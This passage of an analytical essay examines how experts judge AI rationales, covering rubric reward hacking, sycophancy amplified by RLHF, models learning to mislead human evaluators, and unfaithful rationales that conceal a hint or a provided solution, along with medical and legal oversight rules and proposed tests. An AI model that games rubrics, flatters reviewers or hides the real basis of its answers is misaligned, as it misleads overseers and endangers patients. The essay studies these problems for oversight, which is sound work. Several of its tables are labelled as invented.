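(The benchmark's sepsis criteria include early clinical actions, so a lenient grader might give the blood test some credit. The example assumes a strict one.)

The fever claim gains half a point because the heart rate adds the second SIRS sign. Every claim in the new version is true, but the model still makes the same prediction for the same reason, and the rewrite removed the only claim that described what the model used.

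The developer could raise the score just by deleting claims. Removing the two claims that scored 0 would double the score to 0.75, and a rationale that gave only the patient's age would score 1. Averaging over claims sensibly penalises irrelevant statements, but it doesn't penalise omissions.

*T-FIX* is not meant to measure faithfulness, so the example is a problem only for someone who takes a high score as evidence about how the model reached its answer.

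### What the benchmark found

Havaldar and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 100 cases from each of seven tasks. When the models only had to answer and explain, their rationales' average scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 for identifying the emotion in an online comment, but only from 0.36 to 0.56 for predicting sepsis. Telling the models to reason step by step or question their own reasoning generally did not help.

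Higher scores did not reliably go with more accurate answers. Most correlations were small or could easily be due to chance. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that today's best models "do not appear to rely on expert reasoning". The data don't fully support this conclusion, because the scores measure only what the models wrote. The correlation would be weaker if a model relied on a profession's criteria but explained its answer badly, or if it wrote an expert-sounding rationale for an answer it reached some other way.

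The *T-FIX* benchmark needs experts' time only once, which is its main advantage. Earlier evaluations needed experts for every explanation, and one used seven physicians to annotate just 18 explanations of sepsis diagnoses. With *T-FIX*, a hospital could score a new model's rationales on new patients without asking its doctors again. In interviews, the experts agreed with most of the automatic labels, though the medical tasks needed extra revisions. According to the sepsis review, real diagnosis is also more flexible than fixed scoring systems.

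The numerical check of the pipeline is less reassuring. The annotators were doctoral students in machine learning who had worked on the paper. They judged the alignment labels 92% accurate, but their agreement with each other was moderate at best (a kappa of 0.41). These figures are compatible, because kappa can be low even when annotators mostly agree if nearly all the labels are the same. A check by practising clinicians who had no part in the project would be a stronger test.

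### Lawyers who chose better than they scored

Experts may recognise good work more easily than they can score it with a checklist. For *JudgmentBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30 legal tasks, such as revising a clause in a client's favour, three times each, under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. Fifty-one practising attorneys scored all three versions of some tasks with a rubric that other legal experts had written, and for other tasks they chose the better version in each pair.

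| | Choosing between pairs | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Comparisons that favoured the intended better version | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The first row makes the difference look larger than it was for any single judgment because the researchers pooled the attorneys' judgments for each task before calculating the rank correlation. Each pair of quality levels had about 17 choices per task. If 17 independent choices are each right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54% of the time, the majority is right only about 64% of the time. Training normally combines many judgments, so a modest advantage in single judgments becomes a very large one.

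The rubrics often failed to distinguish the versions. When the researchers compared two quality levels on a single criterion, both got the same score about three-quarters of the time. The attorneys may have noticed strategic judgment or persuasive force that no criterion covered, or these rubrics may have measured something other than the differences the researchers created.

Length is another explanation, since the better versions tended to be longer. The researchers regenerated the weaker version in some pairs to reverse which was longer, and collected 300 new choices. They estimate that about 66% of the attorneys' advantage over guessing was associated with length. If that share applied to all the choices, the attorneys would be right about 56% of the time without that part of their advantage, barely more often than the rubrics. However, good legal work may need to be longer, and length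 may have influenced the rubric scores too.

The experiment concerns the quality of legal documents. It doesn't test faithfulness, because nobody examined how Claude produced the documents, or resemblance, because the attorneys did not first do the tasks themselves. It does suggest a trade-off in measuring a rationale's quality. An expert who chooses freely can use knowledge that she can't put into words, but her taste for length and for her own way of reasoning can also influence her choice. The researchers still see value in rubrics, because a rubric shows where a document gained or lost points.

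### Why optimisation widens the gap

An imperfect rating can be a useful guide until a developer uses it to select rationales. Suppose a doctor's rating is the sum of a rationale's soundness and its persuasiveness, which vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. A developer generates several rationales for a case and keeps the one with the highest rating.

| Rationales generated | Winner's rating above average | Winner's soundness above average | Gap |
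|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Selecting the explanations that experts rate highest improves soundness, so it is worth doing. But half of the apparent improvement comes from persuasiveness, and the gap between the rating and actual soundness grows with every increase in selection. Training on expert approval works like selecting from an enormous number of candidates.

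The two qualities do not conflict in this example, but if a model can become more persuasive only by becoming less sound, such as by stating doubtful claims confidently, soundness will eventually fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which true quality rose and then declined as training continued, and reports the same pattern for rubric rewards on tasks unlike those in training. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *RubricArmor* (2026) defines as an increase in an imperfect reward that decreases the true objective.

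If doctors can't tell from reading a rationale whether it is faithful, selecting the rationales they approve of won't improve faithfulness. When the model's real reason looks strange, a faithful rationale will be less persuasive, so selection will tend to remove it.

### What raters' preferences taught models

The early evidence comes from general users, not experts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts a 2023 analysis of existing preference data, in which Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched their own views. The paper also summarises a formal result by Shapira and colleagues, which is roughly that training makes a model agree with users more often if agreeing responses have a higher average learned reward than the model's other possible responses. Even a small bias in each comparison can have this effect, because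 training applies it across all of them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes changing the training so that agreement with users cannot increase.

With the panel of doctors, a model that always gives the fever rationale gets an average bonus of a quarter of a point, while one that can tell from the question how each doctor thinks can give her own reasoning and get the full half point every time.

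In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues showed that approval could rise without any improvement in correctness. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, and compared these judgments with the known answers before and after training the model on human feedback. The training made the model better at convincing people but not at the task. A specialist with an hour might have caught more errors, but reviewers who grade rationales in bulk don't have that long for each one.

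In a more recent study of explanations, *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave a small Llama model mathematics problems together with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solution. The model did better with the solution than without it, by 18 percentage points in one version of the test, but its responses very rarely mentioned using it. A reward model couldn't detect unmentioned use of the solution, so it gave high scores to correct responses that didn't mention the solution and penalised those that did.

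Ferreira and colleagues then generated 16 responses to each problem and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that admitted using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The benefit of having the solution shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so much of the gain came from choosing better responses. Admissions were also rare from the start, which makes these figures less concerning than they look.

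A second task gives stronger evidence. The model had to choose a pronoun for a person whose profession was mentioned, without relying on stereotypes. Selection raised the profession's influence on stereotyped answers from 7.6 to 20.9 points, but the rate at which the model acknowledged this influence in its explanations rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of faithfulness on a rating, because it held the answer fixed. The researchers asked a model the same question ten times, with a cue that pointed to one option, to get two responses with the same answer, only one of which admitted that the cue had influenced it. GPT-4o, acting as a reward model, preferred the unfaithful response 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the model that wrote it. Some cues came with instructions that made admitting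 their influence look like disobedience, but the preference remained strong for cues without such instructions.

GPT-4o is an older model, and its preferences may differ from a doctor's. But a doctor could easily react the same way. She would probably prefer an orderly argument from the patient's symptoms to an admission that the model followed a colleague's guess, even if the model had followed the guess in both cases.

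### When a checklist becomes the target

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how a model can exploit rubrics, even though they should be harder to exploit than general approval because they spell out what counts. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions, with a reward that added up the points for each criterion. They then graded its answers for coverage, using detailed criteria of the kind used in training, and for appropriateness, using physician-written criteria kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

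| | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| After training on added-up points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| After training on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After the ordinary training, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in text.

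This happens because a sum lets easy points replace important ones. If ten criteria are worth one point each, and one is to send the baby to hospital at once, an answer that gives this advice and meets three other criteria scores 4. An answer that omits it but meets seven easy criteria, such as a reminder about fluids, scores 7. The researchers confirmed the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

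Current models already meet simple criteria much more often than those essential to safety. According to a review by Jiang and colleagues, Ismail and colleagues found that leading models met 80% to 90% of simple, low-stakes criteria in five difficult clinical scenarios, but only 32% to 42% of the criteria essential to safety.

Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% did not restore their appropriateness. Grouping related criteria helped more. Each group earns points only if the answer meets all its criteria, and a serious failure, such as delaying urgent care, cancels the whole group. Even then, appropriateness stayed well below its starting level. The untrained model also fell short, because its cautious answers met few of the detailed criteria. A language model did all the grading, so it is unknown how large a decline physicians would see.

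*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of such failures, one of which is an inaccurate grader. When GPT-4o-mini checked the medical criteria during training, the share of newly earned credits that three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The trained model learned to earn points for half-met criteria and statements only roughly on topic. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

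The other cause is the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three stronger models to compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained with the better grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the medical questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

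About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being accurate or for avoiding something. Language models generated the rubrics, but the same pattern appears in HealthBench, a large set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, where 76% of the weight rewards inclusion. This is understandable, since a doctor can list the facts she wants to see but not all the ways an answer could go wrong.

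A rubric that adds up points therefore encourages models to add familiar items to their rationales, while *T-FIX*, which averages scores, encourages them to leave out unfamiliar ones. A model can do either without changing how it reaches its answer.

### Useful reasoning that readers disliked

A developer might also use readers' approval to choose which examples of reasoning a model learns from. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, found that the examples readers liked least could be the most useful. They trained four small models, with between one and eight billion parameters, to answer questions about overlapping dates, such as where else a man worked while he was employed at a certain university. Each training example gave the right answer along with one kind of reasoning:

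- the long, rambling reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model;
- a summary of that reasoning by GPT-4o-mini;
- an explanation of it, also by GPT-4o-mini;
- a short text, built by fixed rules, that named the type of overlap and the relevant fact.

Training on R1's reasoning produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, all except Qwen3-8B. The short, rule-built texts produced the least accurate models. Readers had nearly the opposite preference. They rated R1's reasoning 3.31 out of 5 for helping them understand why the model gave its answer, compared with 4.86 for the rule-built texts. They also found R1's reasoning much more tiring to read.

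The readers were 100 people recruited through Prolific, 25 for each kind of text, and each rated five examples. They were not experts, and the questions needed no professional knowledge. A companion paper, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), reports the same ratings, so the two papers count as one study of readers.

The readers probably disliked R1's reasoning because it was long and disorganised, so their dislike is little evidence of whether they prefer reasoning that resembles their own. The faithfulness questions also covered only whether the reasoning had gaps and agreed with the facts provided. Still, a developer who kept only the reasoning these readers liked would have discarded the best training material for three of the four models.

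It is also unclear how much the content of the reasoning mattered. Qwen3-1.7B did better on the date questions after training on deliberately wrong reasoning with right answers (63.9%) than after training on correct reasoning (52.9%). Correct reasoning did better on a different set of questions, and for a larger Llama model on the date questions. The results could differ again for medical reasoning, and a study with doctors would have to include the doctors' own written reasons among the training texts.

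### The case for training on expert criteria

Rewriting a rationale leaves the model as it was, but training changes the model. If a model writes its reasoning before its answer, rewarding it for considering the right evidence may lead it to better answers. The shared-knowledge view predicts this, and *Rubrics as Rewards* provides the best evidence for it. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with several kinds of reward and compared the results on 1,000 HealthBench conversations:

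| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A language model's overall rating | 23.9% |
| The same kind of rating, made with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics generated without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics generated from reference answers | 35.9% |

Specific criteria clearly made a better reward than a bare rating. Adding a reference answer to the ordinary rating closed most of the gap, so much of the gain seems to come from telling the grader what a good answer contains. This still supports using experts' knowledge, whatever form it takes.

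HealthBench is a favourable test because it grades answers with the same kind of rubric that the training rewarded. GPT-4o-mini was also the grader in both training and testing, and Mahmoud and colleagues later found that models learn to exploit its mistakes. Some of the improvement could therefore come from such reward hacking.

Multiple-choice questions with known answers are harder to exploit because a model can't gain points by writing more impressively. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best rubric method in *Rubrics as Rewards* scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than training on overall ratings. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that training on science rubrics, even with the simple sum of points, also raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on this test, from 41.1% to 44.7%. Training on medical rubrics, however, lowered its accuracy on medical exam questions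 from 65.2% to 62.6%. A larger version of the model improved more in science and stayed about the same in medicine.

The way the points are combined may explain part of the disagreement. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the grader gave one overall mark for the whole list of criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that scoring the list as a whole also recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness. A grader who considers everything together can decide that a reminder about fluids doesn't make up for a missing referral, as the attorneys could when they chose between whole documents.

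None of these experiments checked whether better answers came with more faithful rationales. Sun trains for faithfulness directly, by scoring several versions of a model's reasoning with an automatic measure of faithfulness and training the model to prefer the highest-scoring version to the lowest-scoring one. This method doesn't use expert approval, but its results are limited by the quality of the measure, and different measures of faithfulness disagree.

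## How oversight can use expert approval without relying on it too much

Expert approval is useful evidence about the content of a rationale, but only tests on the model can establish whether the rationale is faithful. Current rules on AI in medicine and law rely heavily on professionals to review a model's output, and some require reviewers to catch problems they can't detect. Several procedures could make reviews more informative, but the evidence for them is mixed or indirect. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that measures how much experts favor rationales that resemble their own reasoning.

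### What current rules ask of reviewers

In the United States, software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions in a 2016 law. One is that the developer intends a clinician to be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and so rely mainly on her own judgment. The FDA (2026), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets this condition in guidance dated 29 January 2026. This replaced a version issued on 6 January. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the condition in other ways.

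Much of this "basis" is information about the software in general. The FDA recommends that developers describe the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation in plain language, so that clinicians can check whether the data came from patients like theirs. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected inputs. It says clinicians benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient. But it does not ask for a perturbation test or any other evidence that the displayed reasons produced the software's recommendation.

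The FDA therefore assumes that a clinician with enough time can notice when a recommendation doesn't suit her patient. This assumption is reasonable, but clinicians may be influenced most by the part of a recommendation's basis that is hardest to verify. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, explanations of a particular decision had more effect than general information about the model, improving performance in one study and increasing agreement with the advice in another.

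The FDA does not rely on review when time is short. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, classify software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a medical device, so the exemption would not cover the sepsis model, however convincing its rationales were. The FDA reasons that urgent decisions leave too little time to consider other information, which makes automation bias worse.

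The exemption also requires that well-understood and accepted sources support the relevance of the software's inputs to patient care. Software that used the hour of a blood test might fail this condition even if the hour predicted illness well, so the exemption gives developers a reason to prefer familiar inputs.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The article does not mention confirmation bias, which could lead overseers to dismiss good advice or accept mistakes that match their own.

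These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in an amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. According to the Council of the EU's statement *Artificial Intelligence*, the EU can limit how the Act applies to medical devices where device law already has similar requirements for AI.

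Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had trained in evaluating AI output, but planted errors still seemed to mislead them. Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. This suits face matching because both people can compare the images, but two doctors who read the same sepsis rationale have no comparable way to check which facts affected the risk score.

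Checking court papers for invented material suits lawyers' abilities better. Part 161 of the New York State Unified Court System's rules (2026), which took effect on 1 June 2026, permits the use of AI in court papers and includes a model rule that judges may adopt. Where a judge has adopted it, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper must review it carefully and "independently ensure" that it contains no invented cases, statutes or other material. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, notes that an older rule already makes everyone who signs a court paper responsible for it. A 2024 ethics opinion from the American Bar Association also asks lawyers to decide how thoroughly to check AI output based on the tool and the task.

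A lawyer can look up a case to see whether it exists. She also doesn't much need to know how the model produced an argument, because the court will judge the argument on its merits.

Even so, Williams points out that a lawyer can discover that a brief omits a controlling decision only by redoing the research. She will also find it harder to notice when the model has misread a real case than when it has invented one. According to Williams, existing studies count the errors of particular legal tools but do not measure how often reviewers catch them. The ethics opinion allows lighter checking after successful testing, but most lawyers have no good tests.

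Williams concludes that legal institutions substitute procedure for evidence. In one case, a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm's written policy required independent verification. The criticism is fair, but a duty to check may still discourage carelessness even if nobody knows how many errors it catches.

### What a reviewer can certify

With enough time and access to the patient's record, a doctor can confirm that the facts in a rationale are true, that her profession would accept the argument, and that each step follows from the evidence. These checks can catch an invented lactate result or a dangerous inference. But she cannot confirm that the stated reasons produced the answer.

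Jiang and colleagues set similar limits on their proposed rubric. A score is a judgment about one response to one case and prompt, not direct evidence of the model's internal reasoning, general competence or benefit to patients. Asking the model to confirm that its stated reasons are its real ones would not solve the problem either. Jiang and colleagues cite research by Zeng and colleagues in which models often mispredicted how changes to a prompt would affect their answers.

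A hospital could write these limits into the form a doctor signs. She can vouch that the facts match the chart and that the argument is medically acceptable, but not that the model reasoned correctly. Williams reports that New York's courts already make a similar distinction. When their technology division approves an AI tool, it vouches for the tool's technical safety but not for its suitability for any particular task.

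The narrower statement would not be enough for a lender, who must tell a rejected applicant which factors the decision actually depended on. The lender's compliance team would need test results for the model as well as an expert's opinion of the reasons.

Any review of written reasons will also reveal less if models come to solve more problems without visible reasoning.

### Recording one's own judgment first

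A doctor who writes down her diagnosis and reasons before seeing the model's may be less likely to adopt its answer without thinking. In the skin-disease experiment by Xu and colleagues, more physicians appeared to defer to the model when they saw its answer first, though the measure was crude. But Jackson and colleagues found one study that compared clinicians' accuracy under the two orders, and they did better when the AI's advice came first.

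Recording a judgment may also strengthen confirmation bias. A doctor who has committed to a diagnosis has a position to defend, and she may take a rationale like her own as proof that she is right.

The formula for the effect of advice on accuracy helps to explain why the evidence is mixed. Let *h* be the share of the doctor's first judgments that are right and *p* the share of the model's advice that is right. Suppose that recording a judgment makes her less willing to change her mind, whoever is right, and lowers both rates of giving way by the same amount, *d*. If her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, then

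change in accuracy from recording first = *d* × (*h* − *p*).

If she is right 70% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, and *d* is 20 percentage points, her accuracy falls by two points. If the model is right only 60% of the time, her accuracy rises by two points. On these assumptions, recording first helps experts who are better than the model and harms those who are worse. It could help both groups if it reduced their acceptance of wrong advice much more than that of right advice.

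Besides considering accuracy on the case, the hospital could use a doctor's recorded reasons to check whether she gives higher marks to rationales that match her own. She should also record her confidence, because in two studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, less confident clinicians were more likely to switch to the AI's answer.

Assessing 1,000 alerts a month independently, at five minutes each, would take about 83 hours. Assessing a random tenth of them would take about eight hours and could still reveal a large preference for familiar reasoning.

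### Testing the model before the review

Doctors' opinions would be more useful if testers first ran perturbation tests and showed the doctors the results. For the sepsis model that relies on the timing of tests, a doctor might read that setting the temperature and heart rate to normal lowered the risk score from 81% to 80%, while moving the blood test to seven in the morning lowered it to 35%. She could then use her medical knowledge to decide whether a hospital should rely on such a model.

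The evidence for this procedure is indirect. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, accuracy figures and traffic-light ratings improved physicians' scores, which suggests that doctors can use an outside check, but neither concerned faithfulness. The specialists recruited by Yeo and colleagues had a numerical analysis of the model, but their judgments of faithfulness still agreed no better than chance. A short list of changes and their effects should be easier to use, but nobody seems to have tried it with clinicians.

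Testers also have to allow for a language model changing its answer when only the wording changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating this sensitivity as a separate source of variation. Testers can measure it by making harmless edits as a control. If the answer changes in 30% of runs after they remove the fever from the record, and in 25% after they only reword the record, the fever accounts for only about five percentage points. Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that unnatural edits can make a model refuse to answer, and that a language model can distort accurate test results when it turns them into prose. Reporting the results in a fixed template would avoid that distortion.

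If a rationale cites five facts, removing each fact alone and each pair of facts requires 15 edited records. Running each of these ten times, along with the original and a reworded version, takes 170 runs. The computing would probably cost much less than a doctor's time. Writing realistic records is harder, because a tester who sets the temperature to normal must also find and change the nurse's note that the patient feels hot.

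### Reviewers from different schools of thought

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that evaluators should accept several valid explanations of a case instead of treating one human explanation as the standard. Their claim is not the result of a trial, but it suggests that a hospital should recruit reviewers who reason in different ways.

A mixed panel is most useful if the hospital also looks at each group's marks separately. Suppose the average marks, which are invented, are as follows:

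| Rationale | Doctors who start from fever | Doctors who start from lactate | Whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.25 |
| Lactate | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.15 |

The two rationales look about equally good, since the panel's averages for them are nearly equal, but each group prefers the one that follows its own reasoning. Resemblance adds half a point on average, which would matter a great deal if all the reviewers belonged to one group.

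A mixed panel needs at least two reviewers for each rationale, and the hospital has to know how each reviewer reasons. Where reviewers work or trained may be a poor guide to how they reason. The contracts professors in the study by Salinas and colleagues came from 14 law schools but all taught from the same casebook.

Nobody seems to have tested whether mixed panels oversee models better. Mixed panels would also miss anything the whole profession overlooks, such as the time of day a blood test is taken.

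### Planting unfaithful rationales

Airports test baggage screeners by occasionally adding the image of a weapon to an X-ray. A hospital could similarly mix rationales it knows are unfaithful into those doctors review. These can come from hint tests, where the testers know that a hint changed the model's answer and can select rationales that don't mention the hint.

In several trials, researchers have planted wrong advice to see whether clinicians follow it, but nobody seems to have planted unfaithful rationales to measure how well professionals detect them. Some of the unfaithful rationales should accompany correct answers, or reviewers could score well just by spotting wrong answers. The test also needs faithful rationales, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every unfaithful one.

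A small test can reveal a near-total inability to detect unfaithfulness. If reviewers truly caught 5% of unfaithful rationales, the chance that they would miss 60 in a row is

0.95^60 ≈ 4.6%.

A hospital whose reviewers catch none of 60 unfaithful rationales can be fairly confident that they detect fewer than 5% of them in general. At five minutes each, those 60 would take one reviewer five hours, plus the time for the faithful ones. Measuring a slight ability to detect unfaithful rationales would require far more of them.

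The hospital should use past cases, so that no planted rationale affects a patient's care. It should also tell reviewers about the test in advance, although this may make them more suspicious than usual, and the results may then overstate their ability to detect unfaithful rationales. A low detection rate would mean that the reviewers' approval is weak evidence of faithfulness. It would not mean that they were careless, because an unfaithful rationale may contain no clue that it is unfaithful.

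### Checking answers against later outcomes

A hospital can also wait to see which patients develop sepsis and compare those outcomes with the marks doctors gave the rationales. This would show whether rationales with high marks tend to accompany correct answers, but not whether the rationales are faithful.

The comparison can be badly misleading if doctors act on the alerts. Suppose one model produces 100 alerts with convincing rationales and 100 with unconvincing ones. In each group, 60 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors treat 80% of the patients with convincing alerts and 40% of the others, and treatment prevents sepsis in half of the treated patients who would otherwise develop it.

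| | Convincing rationale | Unconvincing rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who would develop sepsis if untreated | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, patients treated early | 48 | 24 |
| Cases prevented | 24 | 12 |
| Patients who still develop sepsis | 36 | 48 |

The alerts in both groups were equally accurate. But a hospital that judged them only by how many patients developed sepsis would conclude that the alerts with convincing rationales were less accurate, because doctors had acted on those alerts more often and prevented more cases.

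To avoid this, the hospital could run the model for some months without showing its alerts to the staff who treat patients, and have other doctors grade the rationales. The rationales would then not affect the outcomes, although ordinary treatment still would, as it did for the pneumonia patients with asthma.

Checking outcomes can be slow. Sepsis develops within days, but an appeal against a court decision may take years. It is also unclear whether reviewers would learn from the results. None of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed gave clinicians feedback on their performance, and only one followed clinicians' decisions with AI over time.

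### An experiment to measure the resemblance effect

The procedures above would work better if hospitals knew how much reviewers favour their own reasoning. An experiment could measure this with 100 doctors, 20 past patients and two simple sepsis models whose workings the researchers know. One model depends on temperature and heart rate, and the other on lactate.

1. **Choose the patients.** All 20 have a fever, a fast heart rate and raised lactate, so both models flag all of them and either rationale would be true. Ten went on to develop sepsis and ten had another illness.
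2. **Record the doctors' reasoning.** Each doctor reads the 20 records, gives a diagnosis, and names the finding that weighs most in favour of sepsis and the one that weighs most against it.
3. **Write the rationales.** For each patient, researchers write a fever rationale and a lactate rationale of similar length. A separate panel of doctors, drawn equally from those who start from fever and those who start from lactate, confirms that the two are equally sound and clear.
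4. **Collect the ratings.** At least a month later, each doctor sees the 20 alerts again. Chance decides which rationale she reads and which model it describes. She rates the rationale from 1 to 5 and decides whether to treat the patient.

A rationale that cites fever is faithful only if the model depends on fever. Doctors can't tell this from the wording, which is the same either way, so each alert would also show the model's decisions on four similar patients. If the rationale cites fever but the model raised no alert for a feverish patient with normal lactate, an attentive doctor has a chance to notice the discrepancy.

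The researchers would then fit this equation to the ratings:

rating = β₀ + β₁R + β₂F + β₃C + β₄A + β₅(R × C) + reviewer + text + error

R is 1 if the rationale cites the finding this doctor named as most important, and 0 if it cites the other. F is 1 if the rationale is faithful, C is 1 if the alert is correct, and A is 1 if the doctor had also diagnosed sepsis; otherwise, these three are 0. The reviewer term accounts for strict and lenient doctors, and the text term accounts for rationales that everyone likes or dislikes. Cases where a doctor named neither fever nor lactate would not contribute to the estimate for resemblance.

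The equation includes A because agreement with the answer strongly influenced trust in earlier studies. The R × C term tests whether resemblance matters more when the alert is correct. The following results are invented.

| Estimate | Points on the 1–5 scale | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance, when the alert is wrong (β₁) | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Faithfulness (β₂) | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
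| Correct alert, without resemblance (β₃) | 0.20 | −0.05 to 0.45 |
| Agreement with the doctor's diagnosis (β₄) | 0.80 | 0.71 to 0.89 |
| Extra effect of resemblance when the alert is correct (β₅) | 0.05 | −0.09 to 0.19 |

Resemblance would then add 0.30 points when the alert was wrong and 0.35 when it was correct. Faithfulness would add at most about a tenth of a point, and agreement with the diagnosis would matter more than either. If β₀ were 2.9 and the doctor agreed with a correct alert, an unfaithful rationale for it would average 3.9 if it did not resemble her reasoning and 4.25 if it did, so resemblance alone could determine whether it passed at a hospital with a pass mark of 4.

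If each group of doctors preferred its own rationale for the same patients, the two groups could not both be right about which finding is the better sign.

The three views predict different results:

| Result | Persuasion view | Shared-knowledge view | Validation view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of resemblance | Clearly above zero | Near zero, because both rationales use accepted criteria | Could be above zero |
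| Effect of faithfulness | Near zero | No firm prediction | Near zero |
| Extra effect of resemblance when the alert is correct | Near zero, because familiar reasons also make wrong answers persuasive | Above zero, because familiar reasons help doctors catch errors | No firm prediction |
| Treatment decisions | Resemblance makes doctors follow more alerts, right or wrong | Resemblance helps doctors tell right alerts from wrong ones | High marks are a poor guide to which rationales lead to good decisions |

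The doctors also make treatment decisions because of the last row. Jackson and colleagues recommend measuring clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together, which only five of the studies in their review did. Without the treatment decisions, the experiment could hardly test the validation view, because its supporters care about results for patients, not marks.

If every case contributes, the experiment produces 2,000 ratings. Assuming that ratings still vary by about 0.8 points (one standard deviation) after the equation accounts for everything else, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an average resemblance effect of 0.1 points. The extra effect for correct alerts would have to be about 0.2 points to be detectable. The experiment would need more doctors if they differed greatly in how much they favoured their own reasoning, and more patients to estimate the effect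 of correctness precisely. At five minutes for each of the two readings, the doctors would spend about 330 hours in total.

The researchers should settle on the rating scale and the equation before they collect the final ratings. Jiang and colleagues similarly advise freezing a rubric before testing it on responses that nobody has scored.

The experiment would be more informative with a third model that depends on the timing of blood tests and whose rationale cites the late test. The marks doctors give that rationale would show how heavily they penalise an unfamiliar reason even when it accurately describes how the model works. They would not measure how much doctors favour reasoning that resembles their own, because doctors may have good grounds to find the unfamiliar reason less useful.

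The researchers could also run a perturbation test on the doctors. Some would read a version of a record with normal lactate, and others would read one with a normal temperature and heart rate. If doctors who say they rely on lactate give the same diagnosis when it is normal, their recorded reasons may not be the real reasons for their diagnosis. The experiment could then compare the rationales with how the doctors decide as well as how they explain their decisions, but it would require more readings.
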